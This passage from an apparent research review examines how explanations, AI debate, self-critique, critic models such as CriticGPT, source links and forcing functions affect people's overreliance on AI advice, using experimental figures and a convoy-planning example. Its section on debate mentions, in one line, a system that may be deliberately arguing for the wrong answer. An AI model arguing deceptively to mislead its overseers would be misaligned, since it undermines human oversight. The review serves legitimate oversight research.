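The two-sided format may well reduce overreliance by several points, which would be as large as the harm from one-sided rationales in the earlier experiments. This study can't distinguish a reduction of that size from no effect.

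### What the reasoning traces did

Palod and colleagues report that reasoning traces and one-sided rationales significantly increased "false trust" compared with the answer alone. They define false trust as the share of accepted answers that were wrong, which differs from overreliance because it also depends on how many right answers people accept. But the group that saw the answer alone had the highest false trust, at 47.3%, compared with 41.9% for the trace group. The two groups accepted wrong answers at nearly the same rate (54.2% and 54.0%). These results don't show that a raw trace makes people accept more errors, though with so few judgments the study could have missed a moderate effect in either direction.

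Participants also said whether the text had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. For the traces, 56.5% of responses were positive, compared with 83.0% for the one-sided rationale, even though a different model had written that rationale afterwards without seeing how R1 had worked.

When people found a trace helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 35.6%, and 66.7% of their judgments were correct. The published percentages imply that about 45% of the answers with helpful traces were wrong, compared with about 56% of those with unhelpful traces. An unhelpful trace was therefore a slight warning that the answer was wrong, whereas an unconvincing rationale from the invented System Y was a strong one. A helpful trace was very weak evidence that the answer was right, but people gave it a lot of weight.

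### Two models debating before a human judge

In a debate, each side can also reply to the other. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed the format in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two equally capable models defend different answers, and a judge who knows less picks one. The proposal rests on the hope that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. If so, the model with the right answer has an advantage in a debate. People who read a single adviser's argument don't benefit from this, because they see no rebuttal.

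Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, recruited 507 people to judge questions about little-known scientific and technical developments, such as mirror life. In the basic version, judges first chose between two statements, one true and one false. They then read a debate between two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, each with three turns of up to 100 words, and chose again. Another group questioned a single model that argued for one statement, which was false about half the time.

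Judges who read a debate went from 41.3% correct to 57.6% (p = .028), while those who questioned a single advocate went from 51.3% to 48.8%. Only the debate seems to have helped judges correct their answers.

The starting scores make the comparison less impressive. The researchers had arranged for about half the judges to hold a mistaken belief about the topic, but the debate group happened to start at 41.3%, so it could have improved to 50% by guessing at random. The percentages imply that this group had 92 judges, which gives its final score of 57.6% a rough range of 47% to 68%, including chance. The gap between the two groups' final scores is about nine points, with a rough range from −6 to +24.

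An earlier experiment on COVID-19 claims found a similar gap, with stronger evidence. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after a single advocate (p < .01 for the difference). The single advocate lowered accuracy most among judges who began with the mainstream scientific view, from 63.4% to 55.9%, whereas a debate raised that group's accuracy to 71.1%. People who start out mostly right have more correct judgments that a fluent opposing case could overturn, and hearing the reply seems to protect them.

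In Carro and colleagues' experiment, groups of judges did better still when they voted separately. When each judge's vote was weighted by their stated confidence, group accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it (p = .028). Discussing a debate after reading it did not help groups, which were 63.0% accurate before talking and 62.2% after. This suggests that organisations that use a second reader may do better to collect separate verdicts, although the voting figures come from a new analysis of the same judgments, not a separate experiment.

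Carro and colleagues describe mixed results in the wider research on debate. Debate didn't make judges more accurate in early experiments with short arguments. It beat a single advocate when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. Without that information gap, it hasn't consistently beaten letting the judge answer directly. Another recent paper found that debate helped only when the debaters were better at the question than the judge.

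All these comparisons also favor debate in one respect, because the single advocate defends whichever answer the researchers assign and so is wrong about half the time. A real system recommends the answer it considers best, and may be right 80% or 95% of the time. In a debate, the judge isn't told which answer the system considers best. Judges who are right 58% or 70% of the time after a debate would do better to accept the recommendations of a system they knew to be right 80% of the time, if they had one. Debate makes more sense where nobody knows how often the system is right, or where its developers worry that it may be deliberately arguing for the wrong answer.

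### Does showing both sides create false balance?

The main objection to giving arguments for and against an answer is that a good system's recommendations are mostly right, and arguments against a right answer can only do harm. The evidence supports this objection. Palod and colleagues' participants accepted 67.7% of right answers with the two-sided explanation and 74.0% with the one-sided rationale. That difference isn't significant (p = .114), but the corresponding drop in Si and colleagues' experiment, from 87% to 73%, is significant.

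Applying the earlier break-even formulas to the switch from a one-sided rationale to two-sided text shows when the loss is worth bearing.

| | Palod and colleagues | Si and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer wrong answers accepted | 11.1 points | 21 points |
| Fewer right answers accepted | 6.3 points | 14 points |
| Two-sided text raises accuracy if the system is right less than | 64% of the time | 60% of the time |
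| At 80% right, it pays off if an accepted error is worse than a rejected right answer by a factor of | 2.3 | 2.7 |
| At 95% right, the factor is | 11 | 13 |

The two experiments differ in task, model and format but imply almost the same trade-off, though the agreement is partly luck, given how uncertain each figure is. An organisation that cares only about the number of correct decisions should prefer the one-sided rationale once its system is right about two times in three. If a wrong decision could strand a convoy at a closed bridge, there is a good case for showing both sides when the system is right 80% of the time, and a much weaker one at 95%. These figures assume that people would respond the same way to a more accurate system, which neither experiment tested.

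The drop in acceptance of correct answers is also measured against the one-sided rationale, which raises acceptance of correct and wrong answers alike. In Palod and colleagues' study, people accepted correct answers 67.7% of the time with the two-sided explanation and 60.4% with the answer alone, though the difference wasn't significant (p = .112).

False balance also depends on what the arguments against contain. Palod and colleagues give an example in which R1 had correctly evaluated an integral. The argument in favour works through the calculation, while the argument against contains only a warning that the symmetry property "might be misapplied" and a list of possible errors, such as getting a sign wrong. It doesn't identify any error in the answer. A reader who can do the integral will ignore this, but one who can't may take it as a real reason for doubt. The instruction required reasons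 against every answer, so the presence of objections doesn't indicate whether the answer is right.

Knowing the subject may not protect people from this. Among participants who said they knew the answer immediately, those who saw only the answer judged it correctly 80.0% of the time, compared with 61.5% for those who saw the two-sided explanation. These subgroups are probably small, and Palod and colleagues report no test of the difference. If the difference is real, weak objections led some people to abandon what they knew.

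Better objections would help, but a model can argue only from the data it has. Two paragraphs written from day-old data will both leave out the closed bridge, as will a debate between two models using the same data. The officer would read a fair case for each road without learning that the bridge is closed.

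## Does it help when a model criticises the recommendation?

Two-sided text includes objections to every answer, right or wrong. In a *critique*, a model checks for faults in a recommendation or its rationale. A good critic would produce objections only when it found faults, so an objection could be evidence of a problem.

Developers use critiques in three ways. In a self-critique, the model that recommended the northern road also lists what might be wrong with its advice, and the officer reads both. With a separate critic, a second model comments on the recommendation for the officer. In the third, the model criticises its own draft and rewrites it before the officer sees anything.

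Revising a draft gives the officer no warning, only a finished answer. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) describes an early version, Self-Refine, as a loop of critique and revision. Such a loop helps the officer only if it makes the answers right more often. If p is the share of drafts that are right, and revision corrects a share f of the wrong ones and spoils a share s of the right ones, then:

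change in p = (1 − p) × f − p × s

If 80% of a model's draft answers are right, revising them raises accuracy only if the share of wrong drafts it corrects is more than four times the share of right drafts it spoils. For example, correcting a quarter of the wrong drafts adds 5 right answers per 100, but spoiling one in 20 of the right drafts removes 4, for a net gain of 1. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) cites research in which models' own reasoning led them to abandon correct answers. It also cites a survey that found no successful self-correction from a prompted model's own feedback, except on tasks unusually suited to it.

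### Why a model may miss its own mistake

A model may lack the knowledge to recognise its own mistake, for example because its map is a day old. It can also fail to correct an error that it would correct in someone else's work.

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separated the two causes by planting the same error in two places. In one version, the user's message contained the error, such as a claim that 1 + 1 is 3. In the other, the error appeared in the model's own answer, and the model went on writing from there. Tsui defines the blind spot as:

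blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after an error in its own answer) / (accuracy after the same error in the user's message)

Across 14 open-source models without reasoning training, the blind spot averaged 64.5%. A model with that blind spot that recovered from 60% of errors in the user's messages would recover from only about 21% of the same errors in its own answers. Anthropic's commercial models Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude Sonnet 4 had blind spots of 52.5% and 41.4%.

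Tsui attributes the gap to training data. The examples used to teach models to answer questions rarely include self-correction, while the data for reasoning models are full of words like "wait" and "however". Adding "Wait" after the planted error cut the blind spot by 89.3%. Current reasoning models therefore probably have a smaller blind spot than the models Tsui tested. An officer who asks a chatbot to criticise its last answer also gives it a stronger prompt than these models had.

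*Cross-Context Review* proposes giving the answer to a fresh session of the same model, which would then treat it as someone else's text. Tsui's results on natural errors suggest this has limits. When Tsui took mistakes that models had made and left uncorrected, and attributed them to the user, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. The models may be unable to recognise the rest wherever they appear, in which case a fresh session wouldn't help.

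### Early tests with human readers

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models to summarise some aspect of a text and to criticise such summaries. They then asked people to list as many faults in a summary as they could, either alone or with up to eight critiques from the model. People who saw the critiques found about 50% more faults.

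More criticisms aren't necessarily better ones, so the researchers also had people write summaries with a deliberate, hard-to-spot flaw. Readers working alone found the intended flaw 27% of the time, and readers with the model's critiques found it 45% of the time. The summaries' writers judged 73% of the unaided readers' criticisms valid and 71% of the aided readers' criticisms, so the critiques didn't noticeably lower the readers' standards.

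Those figures are for a model criticising human writing. When the same model criticised its own summaries, readers who had its critiques found fault with 78% of summaries instead of 54%, and the average rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. These summaries had no planted flaws, so the results don't show how much of the extra criticism was deserved. The model also had to criticise every summary, even a perfect one, so readers never saw it approve one.

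McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, tested CriticGPT, a separate critic model in the GPT-4 family that OpenAI had trained with human ratings to comment on faults in code. Paid reviewers inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written. CriticGPT caught substantially more of these bugs than other reviewers, who had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent around 50 minutes on each program.

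CriticGPT also reported more nonexistent bugs than human reviewers did. Critiques that made more claims were more likely to catch a real bug, but they also contained more false claims. Reviewers who started from CriticGPT's comments, and could delete or edit them, wrote more complete reviews than reviewers working alone. They reported fewer nonexistent bugs than CriticGPT, but more than unaided reviewers. They caught about as many real bugs as CriticGPT did alone, so they helped mostly by removing false claims.

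Every program in these tests contained a known bug, so the tests couldn't measure how often CriticGPT objected to sound code. McAleese and colleagues came closer to measuring this when they ran CriticGPT on answers, mostly not about code, that a first reviewer had rated flawless. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a second reviewer read the answer with the critique, and in 24% of these cases decided that the critique had found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. Without critiques, a second reviewer rated a "flawless" answer that poorly only 6% of the time.

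The critic clearly drew attention to something, but the comparison favours it. The 24% covers only answers the critic had objected to, and the reviewers had just read an argument that the answer was bad. With no answer key, some of them may have been persuaded by that argument. In the other 76% of cases, the reviewer didn't find a serious problem even after reading the objection.

CriticGPT also started from the same saved copy of a model as ChatGPT, so the two probably shared much of their knowledge and many of the same gaps. A critic from another developer, or one with access to newer data, would be more independent of ChatGPT.

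### Newer experiments

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that people who are "spoon-fed" an answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer to the assistant that is supposed to help them check. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, found some evidence of this in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025). They asked online workers to judge whether single sentences from answers by Gemini, Google's model, were accurate. A separate checking model searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict.

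The researchers gave ten groups of about 72 people each different parts of the checker's output. Their main results concern the 280 sentences on which the checker was least confident. The checker was right on only about 60% of these, and people working alone did better.

| What people saw | Accuracy where the checker was right | Accuracy where the checker was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
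| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly lower than with no help (p < .001) |

Showing people the checker's reasoning and verdict helped most when the checker was right, but when it was wrong, they relied on it too much and did worse than unaided. Showing quotations without a verdict helped when the checker was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong, perhaps because some of the quotations were useful even when the checker had drawn the wrong conclusion from them.

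With practice, the workers' unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences rose from 75.1% to 82.7%. After that, the quotations no longer made a detectable difference on the hard sentences (p = .647), and a full display with the verdict and a confidence score significantly lowered the workers' accuracy (p = .004). A critic that helps beginners can therefore mislead the same people once they have improved.

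Jain and colleagues chose the hardest sentences for their checker, so the harm would be smaller on an ordinary mix. Their checker could endorse a sentence as well as object to it, so it isn't a pure critic.

*Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) reports a test closer to self-critique. Thirty-two university graduates answered exam questions that were too hard for most of them. In one stage, they saw two worked answers from one of Alibaba's Qwen models. In the next, they also saw two critiques of those answers from the same model.

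| Correct answers | Person alone | With two worked answers | With the model's critiques as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, smaller model | 43.8% | 53.1% | 56.3% |
| Mathematics, larger model | 43.8% | 68.8% | 70.3% |
| English, smaller model | 34.4% | 59.4% | 67.2% |

Most of the improvement came from the worked answers. The percentages fit a set of 64 questions, which would mean the critiques added two, one and five correct answers. Even the largest gain has a rough range of −9 to +24 points. Having the model criticise its own critiques as well lowered accuracy slightly in all three rows. The researchers see the overall pattern as encouraging, but it is very weak evidence that the critiques themselves helped. They also had no group that saw an answer without its working.

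*It makes you think* (2025) studied the effect of adding short critiques and alternatives to an AI system's suggestions as 24 people used it to draw up shortlists. The critiques reportedly prompted people to reflect on their choices, but the paper leaves measuring the effect to later research. Doubt doesn't always change a decision, though. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026), Liu, Zhou and colleagues planted errors in a chatbot's answers and recorded how 77 people used the answers. People who relied heavily on the chatbot sometimes hesitated over an answer and asked a follow-up question, then accepted the error anyway, in effect reassured by the chatbot's reply.

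No experiment described here compares groups given a recommendation alone, a recommendation with a rationale, and a recommendation with both a rationale and the model's critique of its own answer. Palod and colleagues had the first two groups, but they always presented arguments against an answer together with arguments for it. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* compared a bare prediction with probabilities, an expert's explanation and a language model's explanation, but did not include a critique.

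Its results on law-school logic questions show that a plain rationale can sometimes work well. People given the language model's explanation followed 89.2% of right predictions and recovered from 47.5% of wrong ones, the best figures for any display. They got 72.5% of the questions right, compared with 48.5% for people who saw only the prediction and 60% for the model alone. A critique would have to improve on the explanation alone to be worth adding. The explanations may have worked there because a logic question contains everything a reader needs to test an argument.

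### Explanations that contradict themselves

The closest evidence on what happens when readers see a fault in a rationale comes from the experiment by Kim and colleagues, in which three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One was the explanation with the Brazilian population figures. Another was that skin has a higher percentage of water than lungs, but it gave 64% for skin and 83% for lungs. The third was that the platypus is the only mammal that doesn't give birth to live young, but it also mentioned echidnas, which don't either.

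| Explanation for the wrong answer | Responses | Agreed with the wrong answer | Rating of the justification (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | 461 | 83.3% | 5.59 |
| Self-contradicting | 155 | 69.7% | 5.13 |

Both differences are significant (p = .002 and p = .028). Nineteen participants wrote that they had disagreed with the assistant when it contradicted itself. Even so, people rated the faulty justifications above the scale's midpoint.

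Kim and colleagues planned this analysis in advance, but they didn't assign the contradictions at random, so people might have doubted those three answers anyway. A controlled test would randomly show people either a consistent or a contradictory explanation for the same answer. Kim and colleagues also write in their introduction that people relied less on answers with contradictory explanations than on answers with no explanation, but that gap is about 3.5 points, smaller than its margin of error.

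If the effect is real, readers treat a fault as a warning when they notice it. A critic that pointed out contradictions might help readers who missed them. Kim and colleagues suggest highlighting contradictions automatically, but they didn't test this. Having the model revise its draft could instead hurt readers, because if it removes the contradiction but keeps the wrong answer, they lose the only visible warning.

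### What an objection is worth

Whether a critic helps depends on how often it objects to wrong recommendations and how often to right ones. Suppose a system makes 100 recommendations, 80 of them right, and a critic objects to 60% of the wrong ones and 20% of the right ones.

| Of 100 recommendations (invented figures) | Critic objects | Critic is silent |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 16 | 64 |
| Wrong | 12 | 8 |
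| Total | 28 | 72 |
| Chance that the recommendation is right | 57% | 89% |

The critic is three times as likely to object to a wrong recommendation as to a right one, but only 12 of its 28 objections are sound, so a recommendation it objects to is still more likely to be right than wrong. If there are two options and the officer switches at every objection, he makes 76 correct decisions, keeping 64 right recommendations and correcting 12 wrong ones. He would make 80 if he ignored the critic and accepted every recommendation. Switching is worthwhile only if accepting a wrong recommendation is more than 16/12, or about 1.3, times as bad as rejecting a right one, which is probably true when a wrong recommendation would send a convoy to a closed bridge.

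The officer does much better by treating an objection as a reason to look further. If he investigates only the 28 recommendations that drew objections, instead of all 100, and always finds the truth, he makes 92 correct decisions.

A critic that objects less often can be more useful to an officer who has no time to investigate. In Kim and colleagues' materials, 3 of 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, and none of the 12 for right answers did. At those rates, a critic that objected only to contradictions would catch 5 of the 20 wrong recommendations and raise no false objections. An officer who switched at every objection would then make 85 correct decisions. But 12 explanations are too few to show that contradictions never accompany right answers, since a true rate of 20% could still produce none in 12.

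### When the critic says nothing

When the critic raises no objection, the chance that the recommendation is right rises from 80% to 89%. But an officer who takes this as clearance stops checking, and he then accepts all 8 of the wrong recommendations that the critic missed.

Whether the critic helps the officer depends on how many wrong recommendations he would catch without it. With the critic, he accepts 8 of the 20 wrong recommendations, assuming that he resolves every objection correctly. A hurried officer who catches 20% on his own would accept 16 without the critic, so it halves his errors. A careful officer who catches 70% would accept only 6, so he does worse with the critic because he has replaced his own checks with weaker ones. The critic does harm when the officer would catch more than 60% on his own, because the critic catches only 60%.

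If the careful officer kept checking the cases where the critic raised no objection as thoroughly as before, and his chance of catching an error didn't depend on whether the critic had missed it, he would accept only 2.4 errors. The display could encourage him to keep checking by stating what the critic has checked. For example, it could show "No contradiction found in the route data, last updated yesterday" instead of a green tick, which would suggest a much broader check.

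A model that offers no criticism may also have detected a flaw. Saunders and colleagues found signs that their models could tell that some answers were flawed even when they failed to put the flaw into words, and this gap didn't clearly shrink in larger models. They trained those models in 2022, and newer ones may be better at describing the flaws they detect.

### The cost of false objections

If each objection takes half an hour to investigate, the officer spends 14 hours on all 28, including 8 hours on the 16 false objections, where the recommendation was right. If he doesn't have time to investigate, he may send up to 16 convoys by the worse road.

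A false objection can also persuade readers to reject a right answer. Readers who can't tell a good argument for a recommendation from a bad one are unlikely to do better with arguments against it. Workers in Jain and colleagues' study trusted a mistaken checker for much the same reason.

False objections also become a larger share of all objections as the recommendations improve. If the system is right 95% of the time and the critic stays the same, the critic raises 3 sound objections and 19 false ones per 100 recommendations, so an officer who investigates an objection finds a real fault about one time in seven. People who get that many false alarms tend to stop responding to alarms. To keep the share of sound objections at 12 in 28, the critic would have to object to about 4% of right recommendations instead of 20%, without missing any more of the wrong ones.

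## What else reduces acceptance of wrong advice, and at what cost?

An officer who investigates every objection from a critic will spend much of the day on false alarms. Designers can also try remedies that give the officer no extra argument to weigh, such as adding links to sources, delaying the advice, rewording it, or having the system ask questions or decline to answer. Any of these might reduce overreliance just by making people reluctant to accept advice, which raises the threshold c and makes them reject more right advice too. A better remedy would raise d′, so that people reject wrong advice and keep the right advice.

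### Links to sources

In half of the responses that Kim and colleagues showed their participants, three clickable links followed the answer from the invented assistant, Theta.

| Participants who gave Theta's answer | No links | Links | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare answer, right | 67.2% | 73.4% | +6.2 points |
| Bare answer, wrong | 78.2% | 68.2% | −10.0 points |
| With explanation, right | 78.2% | 79.9% | +1.7 points |
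| With explanation, wrong | 82.8% | 76.9% | −5.9 points |

With bare answers, links affected agreement with right and wrong answers in significantly different ways (p = .002). Participants got better at telling when Theta was wrong (d′ rose from −0.33 to 0.15), but they didn't become warier of it in general (c barely moved, from −0.61 to −0.55). A d′ of 0.15 is still poor, partly because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong.

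The gain was smaller when Theta also gave an explanation, though the difference may be due to chance. Participants opened a link on about 28% of the responses without an explanation and about 24% of those with one. Even participants who opened a link usually gave the wrong answer when Theta was wrong.

Links slowed people down, mostly on questions where Theta was wrong and checking was worthwhile. When added to bare answers, they increased the time per question by about 11 seconds when Theta was right and 30 seconds when it was wrong. Forty-five participants wrote that they had gone against Theta when the linked pages contradicted it. Links also made people more confident when Theta was wrong (from 4.92 to 5.43 out of 7), although about two-thirds of them still answered incorrectly.

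The links in this experiment were unusually good. They came from Perplexity AI, a search engine built on language models, and the researchers found them all real and relevant. Kim and colleagues cite an evaluation of similar search engines that found many inaccurate sources and unsupported statements. Some participants wrote that simply having links made an answer more credible, so bad links might make wrong answers more persuasive.

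A designer could also show the links without the explanation. People then accept fewer wrong answers (68.2% instead of 76.9%) but also fewer right ones (73.4% instead of 79.9%). By the break-even formula, dropping the explanation raises accuracy only if the system is right less than 57% of the time. If the system is right 80% of the time, dropping the explanation is worthwhile if accepting a wrong answer is at least three times as bad as rejecting a right one.

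### Evidence in the same window

Few people follow links, perhaps because they lead to another page. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), participants could open the evidence on the same screen with a single click. Each of the 208 participants saw eight claims from fact-checking websites, with a language model's verdict, its certainty as a percentage and two evidence documents. For each claim, they chose whether to use the AI's prediction or do more research.

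One group saw only the model's verdict and its certainty. A second group also read an explanation of the verdict, and a third read an explanation of why the model was more or less certain. Both kinds of explanation referred to passages in the documents.

| | No explanation | Verdict explained | Uncertainty explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right predictions used | 72.8% | 76.1% | 71.4% |
| Wrong predictions used | 35.5% | 39.5% | 32.1% |
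| Participants who opened every document | 83% | 57% | 55% |

People used the evidence far more than they had used links. About 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three never opened any. But the explanations led people to read less, even when the evidence was one click away.

The type of explanation made no significant difference to reliance (p = .164), and d′ was about 1.0 in all three groups. Warren and colleagues conclude that explanations need not cause overreliance when people can see the evidence. The experiment can't establish this because it had no comparison group without the evidence. People also accepted wrong predictions four points more often when verdicts were explained, about the same increase as in the earlier experiments. With so few judgments, the true effect could be anything from a four-point decrease to a 12-point increase.

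Participants accepted wrong predictions much less often than people did on the factual questions or the used-car task, but they also had an easier way to refuse, because they could choose "do more research" without committing to the opposite answer. The researchers added this option and a five-minute limit after early testers read the evidence closely and ignored the AI.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* includes this same experiment, so its link between trusting a system and skipping the system's evidence is not a separate result. Si and colleagues did compare evidence with prose. Their readers were about as accurate overall with Wikipedia paragraphs as with ChatGPT's explanation, but took much longer with the paragraphs.

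### Making people think first

Doctors and pilots use checklists and deliberate pauses to interrupt hasty judgments. Researchers call these *cognitive forcing functions*. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied them to AI advice in *To Trust or to Think*, before language models wrote most explanations.

Their 199 participants looked at photographs of meals. They had to choose which ingredient to remove, the one highest in carbohydrates, and what to replace it with, each from a list of about ten. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. It explained its suggested replacements with figures for carbohydrate reduction and similarity of flavour, not with an argument. Some participants saw the advice immediately, and some had no AI. The others faced one of three forcing functions:

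- **Deciding first.** They made their own choice, then saw the advice and could revise.
- **Waiting.** They waited 30 seconds for the advice.
- **Asking.** They saw the advice only if they clicked for it.

| Ingredient to remove | No AI | Advice at once | Forcing function |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrong, participant followed it | none | 64% | 48% |
| AI wrong, participant correct | 49% | 8% | 27% |
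| All questions, participant correct | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing functions cut overreliance on this choice by 16 points (p = .003) but didn't improve overall accuracy, which implies that people did worse on the questions the AI got right. Since a quarter of the AI's answers were wrong, the figures imply that participants followed right advice about 72% of the time when they saw it at once and 67% with a forcing function. These rates give a d′ of about 0.2 without forcing and 0.5 with it, while c rises from about −0.5 to −0.2. So the forcing functions made people warier and probably a little more discerning, though these estimates rest on rounded averages.

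Forcing functions left much of the harm in place. When the AI was wrong, people without AI found the right ingredient nearly twice as often as people with a forcing function. On the full decision, which also included choosing a replacement, overreliance fell from 30% to 26%, but the drop wasn't statistically significant.

Participants rated the designs with forcing functions as more complex (2.95 out of 5, against 2.64). They also trusted and liked these designs slightly less, but neither difference was significant. Participants who did better when the AI was wrong tended to trust the system less and to be less willing to use it again. This makes forcing functions awkward for a company that judges its product by user satisfaction.

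Forcing functions also helped some people more than others. When the AI was wrong, participants who enjoy mental effort, according to a short questionnaire, got the full decision right 11% of the time with a forcing function and 2% without one. For the other participants, the rise from 3% to 6% wasn't statistically significant.

The experiment found no significant differences among the three forcing functions, so it doesn't show which to choose. The added time is easiest to estimate for waiting, at half a minute per decision. A planning staff has time for that, but a Patriot crew with about a minute to identify a target doesn't.

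Having people decide before they see the AI's advice has since become routine in research, and most of the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed did this. The overreliance those studies report therefore remained even with one forcing function in place.

*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), a later paper on AI-assisted writing, also warns that too much disruption can increase mental load, worsen performance or reduce trust. It attributes the earlier benefit to making people consider why a suggestion might be wrong. None of the three designs above asked people to do that, so the 16-point drop is not evidence that doing so helps.

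### Disclaimers, highlighted words and missing conclusions

Changing the text of the advice is easier than changing the procedure. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) randomly assigned 400 crowd workers to ordinary advice from GPT-4o or to one of three altered versions. The ordinary advice already included an explanation, so the experiment tested ways to reduce overreliance on advice that comes with a rationale.

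- **Disclaimer.** Every piece of advice ended with a sentence that began "Remember to verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem".
- **Highlighting.** Words that the model had given a low probability appeared in red or pink. The cut-offs correspond to probabilities of about 37% and 61%.
- **Implicit answer.** The text gave the reasoning but left the reader to work out the conclusion.

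Participants answered two hard law-school logic questions and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two photographed jars. They answered alone first, and half of the advice was bad. On the jars, the researchers measured how far people moved towards the advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Someone who first guesses 600, sees advice of 800 and settles on 700 has a weight of 0.5.

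On the logic questions, highlighting and implicit answers both significantly reduced acceptance of wrong advice. They also seemed to reduce acceptance of right advice, though that drop wasn't significant. Only the disclaimer reduced both overreliance and underreliance compared with ordinary advice. On the jar task, no version made people better at choosing when to follow the advice.

Bo and colleagues summarise performance as the acceptance rate for right advice divided by the acceptance rate for wrong advice, counting only cases in which the person and the AI had disagreed. This ratio can rise when people become more cautious, even if they are no better at telling right advice from wrong. A person who accepts 69% of right advice and 50% of wrong advice has a ratio of 1.4 and a d′ (a measure of how well they tell the two apart) of 0.5. If the same person becomes more cautious and accepts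 49% and 30%, the ratio rises to 1.6, but d′ is unchanged. The slightly higher ratios for highlighting and implicit answers are therefore not evidence of better judgment.

The disclaimer's success is harder to dismiss, since both rates improved. But the result comes from two logic questions, and it was the only clear improvement among several comparisons. A disclaimer attached to all advice can't show which advice is wrong; it can only prompt people to check. They can check a logic question because they have all the facts, but checking is nearly impossible with a photograph of a jar. In Skitka's flight experiment, adding the word "Verify" to every directive had no effect. Bo and colleagues expect people to learn to ignore a permanent warning.

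Readers took significantly longer with implicit answers. Highlighting gave people a worse opinion of the advice and changed their reliance on it less than the other versions did. Readers may also misunderstand what highlighting means. A model can have low confidence in its choice between two synonyms and high confidence in a false fact, in which case the highlighting would mark the harmless word.

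### When the assistant asks questions first

An assistant that asks about the user's needs before answering should give advice that fits them better, but the advice can still be wrong. It might ask the convoy officer whether speed or concealment matters more, and then recommend the northern road because it is fast, even though the bridge is closed.

Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, tested how such questions affect how closely people check an assistant's answers. The 180 participants each made three everyday plans, such as choosing a smart lock and having it installed. The brief set three firm requirements. In two of the three plans, the assistant's answer broke one requirement, for example by proposing installation in two weeks when the limit was one. Half the participants first answered two questions about their preferences, such as whether they wanted to install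 the lock themselves, and the assistant's answer always respected their replies.

| | No questions | Questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Sound answers accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty answers accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Time spent reviewing the answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |

Both rises in acceptance are significant (p = .039 and p = .034). The threshold c fell from 0 to about −0.4, while d′ stayed close to 0.6. Some of the extra acceptance was reasonable, because the answers now matched people's preferences, but the faulty answers still broke a requirement shown on the screen.

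Participants who had answered the assistant's questions were more satisfied and felt better understood, but their general trust in the assistant was no higher. They accepted 60% of faulty answers when the fault concerned a topic the assistant had asked about, and 43% when it concerned another topic (p = .019). People who had discussed installation seem to have assumed that the assistant had dealt with it. The experiment tested questions only together with answers that reflected participants' replies, so it can't separate the effect of feeling understood from that of the better fit of the answers.

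After the experiment, participants said whether they had noticed each fault. Those who had noticed the specific fault accepted the faulty paragraph 24% of the time. Those who had suspected a problem but couldn't identify it accepted it 90% of the time, compared with 92% for those who had noticed nothing. This suggests that a warning that names no particular fault would do little.

### When the system declines to answer

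A system could also give no advice where its advice is likely to be wrong. Suppose a system answers 100 two-option questions and gets 80 right. If people accept 80% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones, they make 72 correct decisions and accept 12 wrong answers. If the system declines to answer 20 of the questions, including 12 it would have got wrong, the number of accepted wrong answers falls to 4.8. But people must answer those 20 questions alone, and total accuracy rises only if they get more than 56% of them right.

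This calculation assumes that people treat the remaining advice as they did before. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, found that they may not. They analysed 455 people who made eight personal-finance decisions, answering each one before seeing any AI advice. One group received advice every time. The other learned that the AI would advise only when its input was likely to help, and saw "No advice available" on two of the middle four decisions. The researchers measured acceptance on the last two decisions, when both groups received advice.

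Among the roughly 30% of participants who rated their own financial skills highest, acceptance rose from 38.2% to 53.3%. Among the rest, it fell from 73.4% to 68.1%, which could be due to chance. The difference between the two effects was significant (p = .016). Across all participants, acceptance was about 64% in both conditions.

The advice was always right, so the experiment did not measure overreliance. However, the researchers randomly chose the two decisions on which the system gave no advice, so it only appeared to be selective. Self-rated experts accepted more of its advice anyway, and they would probably have accepted more wrong advice too. The extra trust is justified if a real system withholds advice in the right cases.

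Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the rise to reduced mental effort, since people with firm views tire of reconciling them with a machine's. Irritation is another possible cause. On two of the middle decisions, the group that always got advice was recommended a particular good option, even if they had already picked an equally good one. These needless corrections might have annoyed the self-rated experts and made them less likely to accept later advice.

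### What each remedy buys

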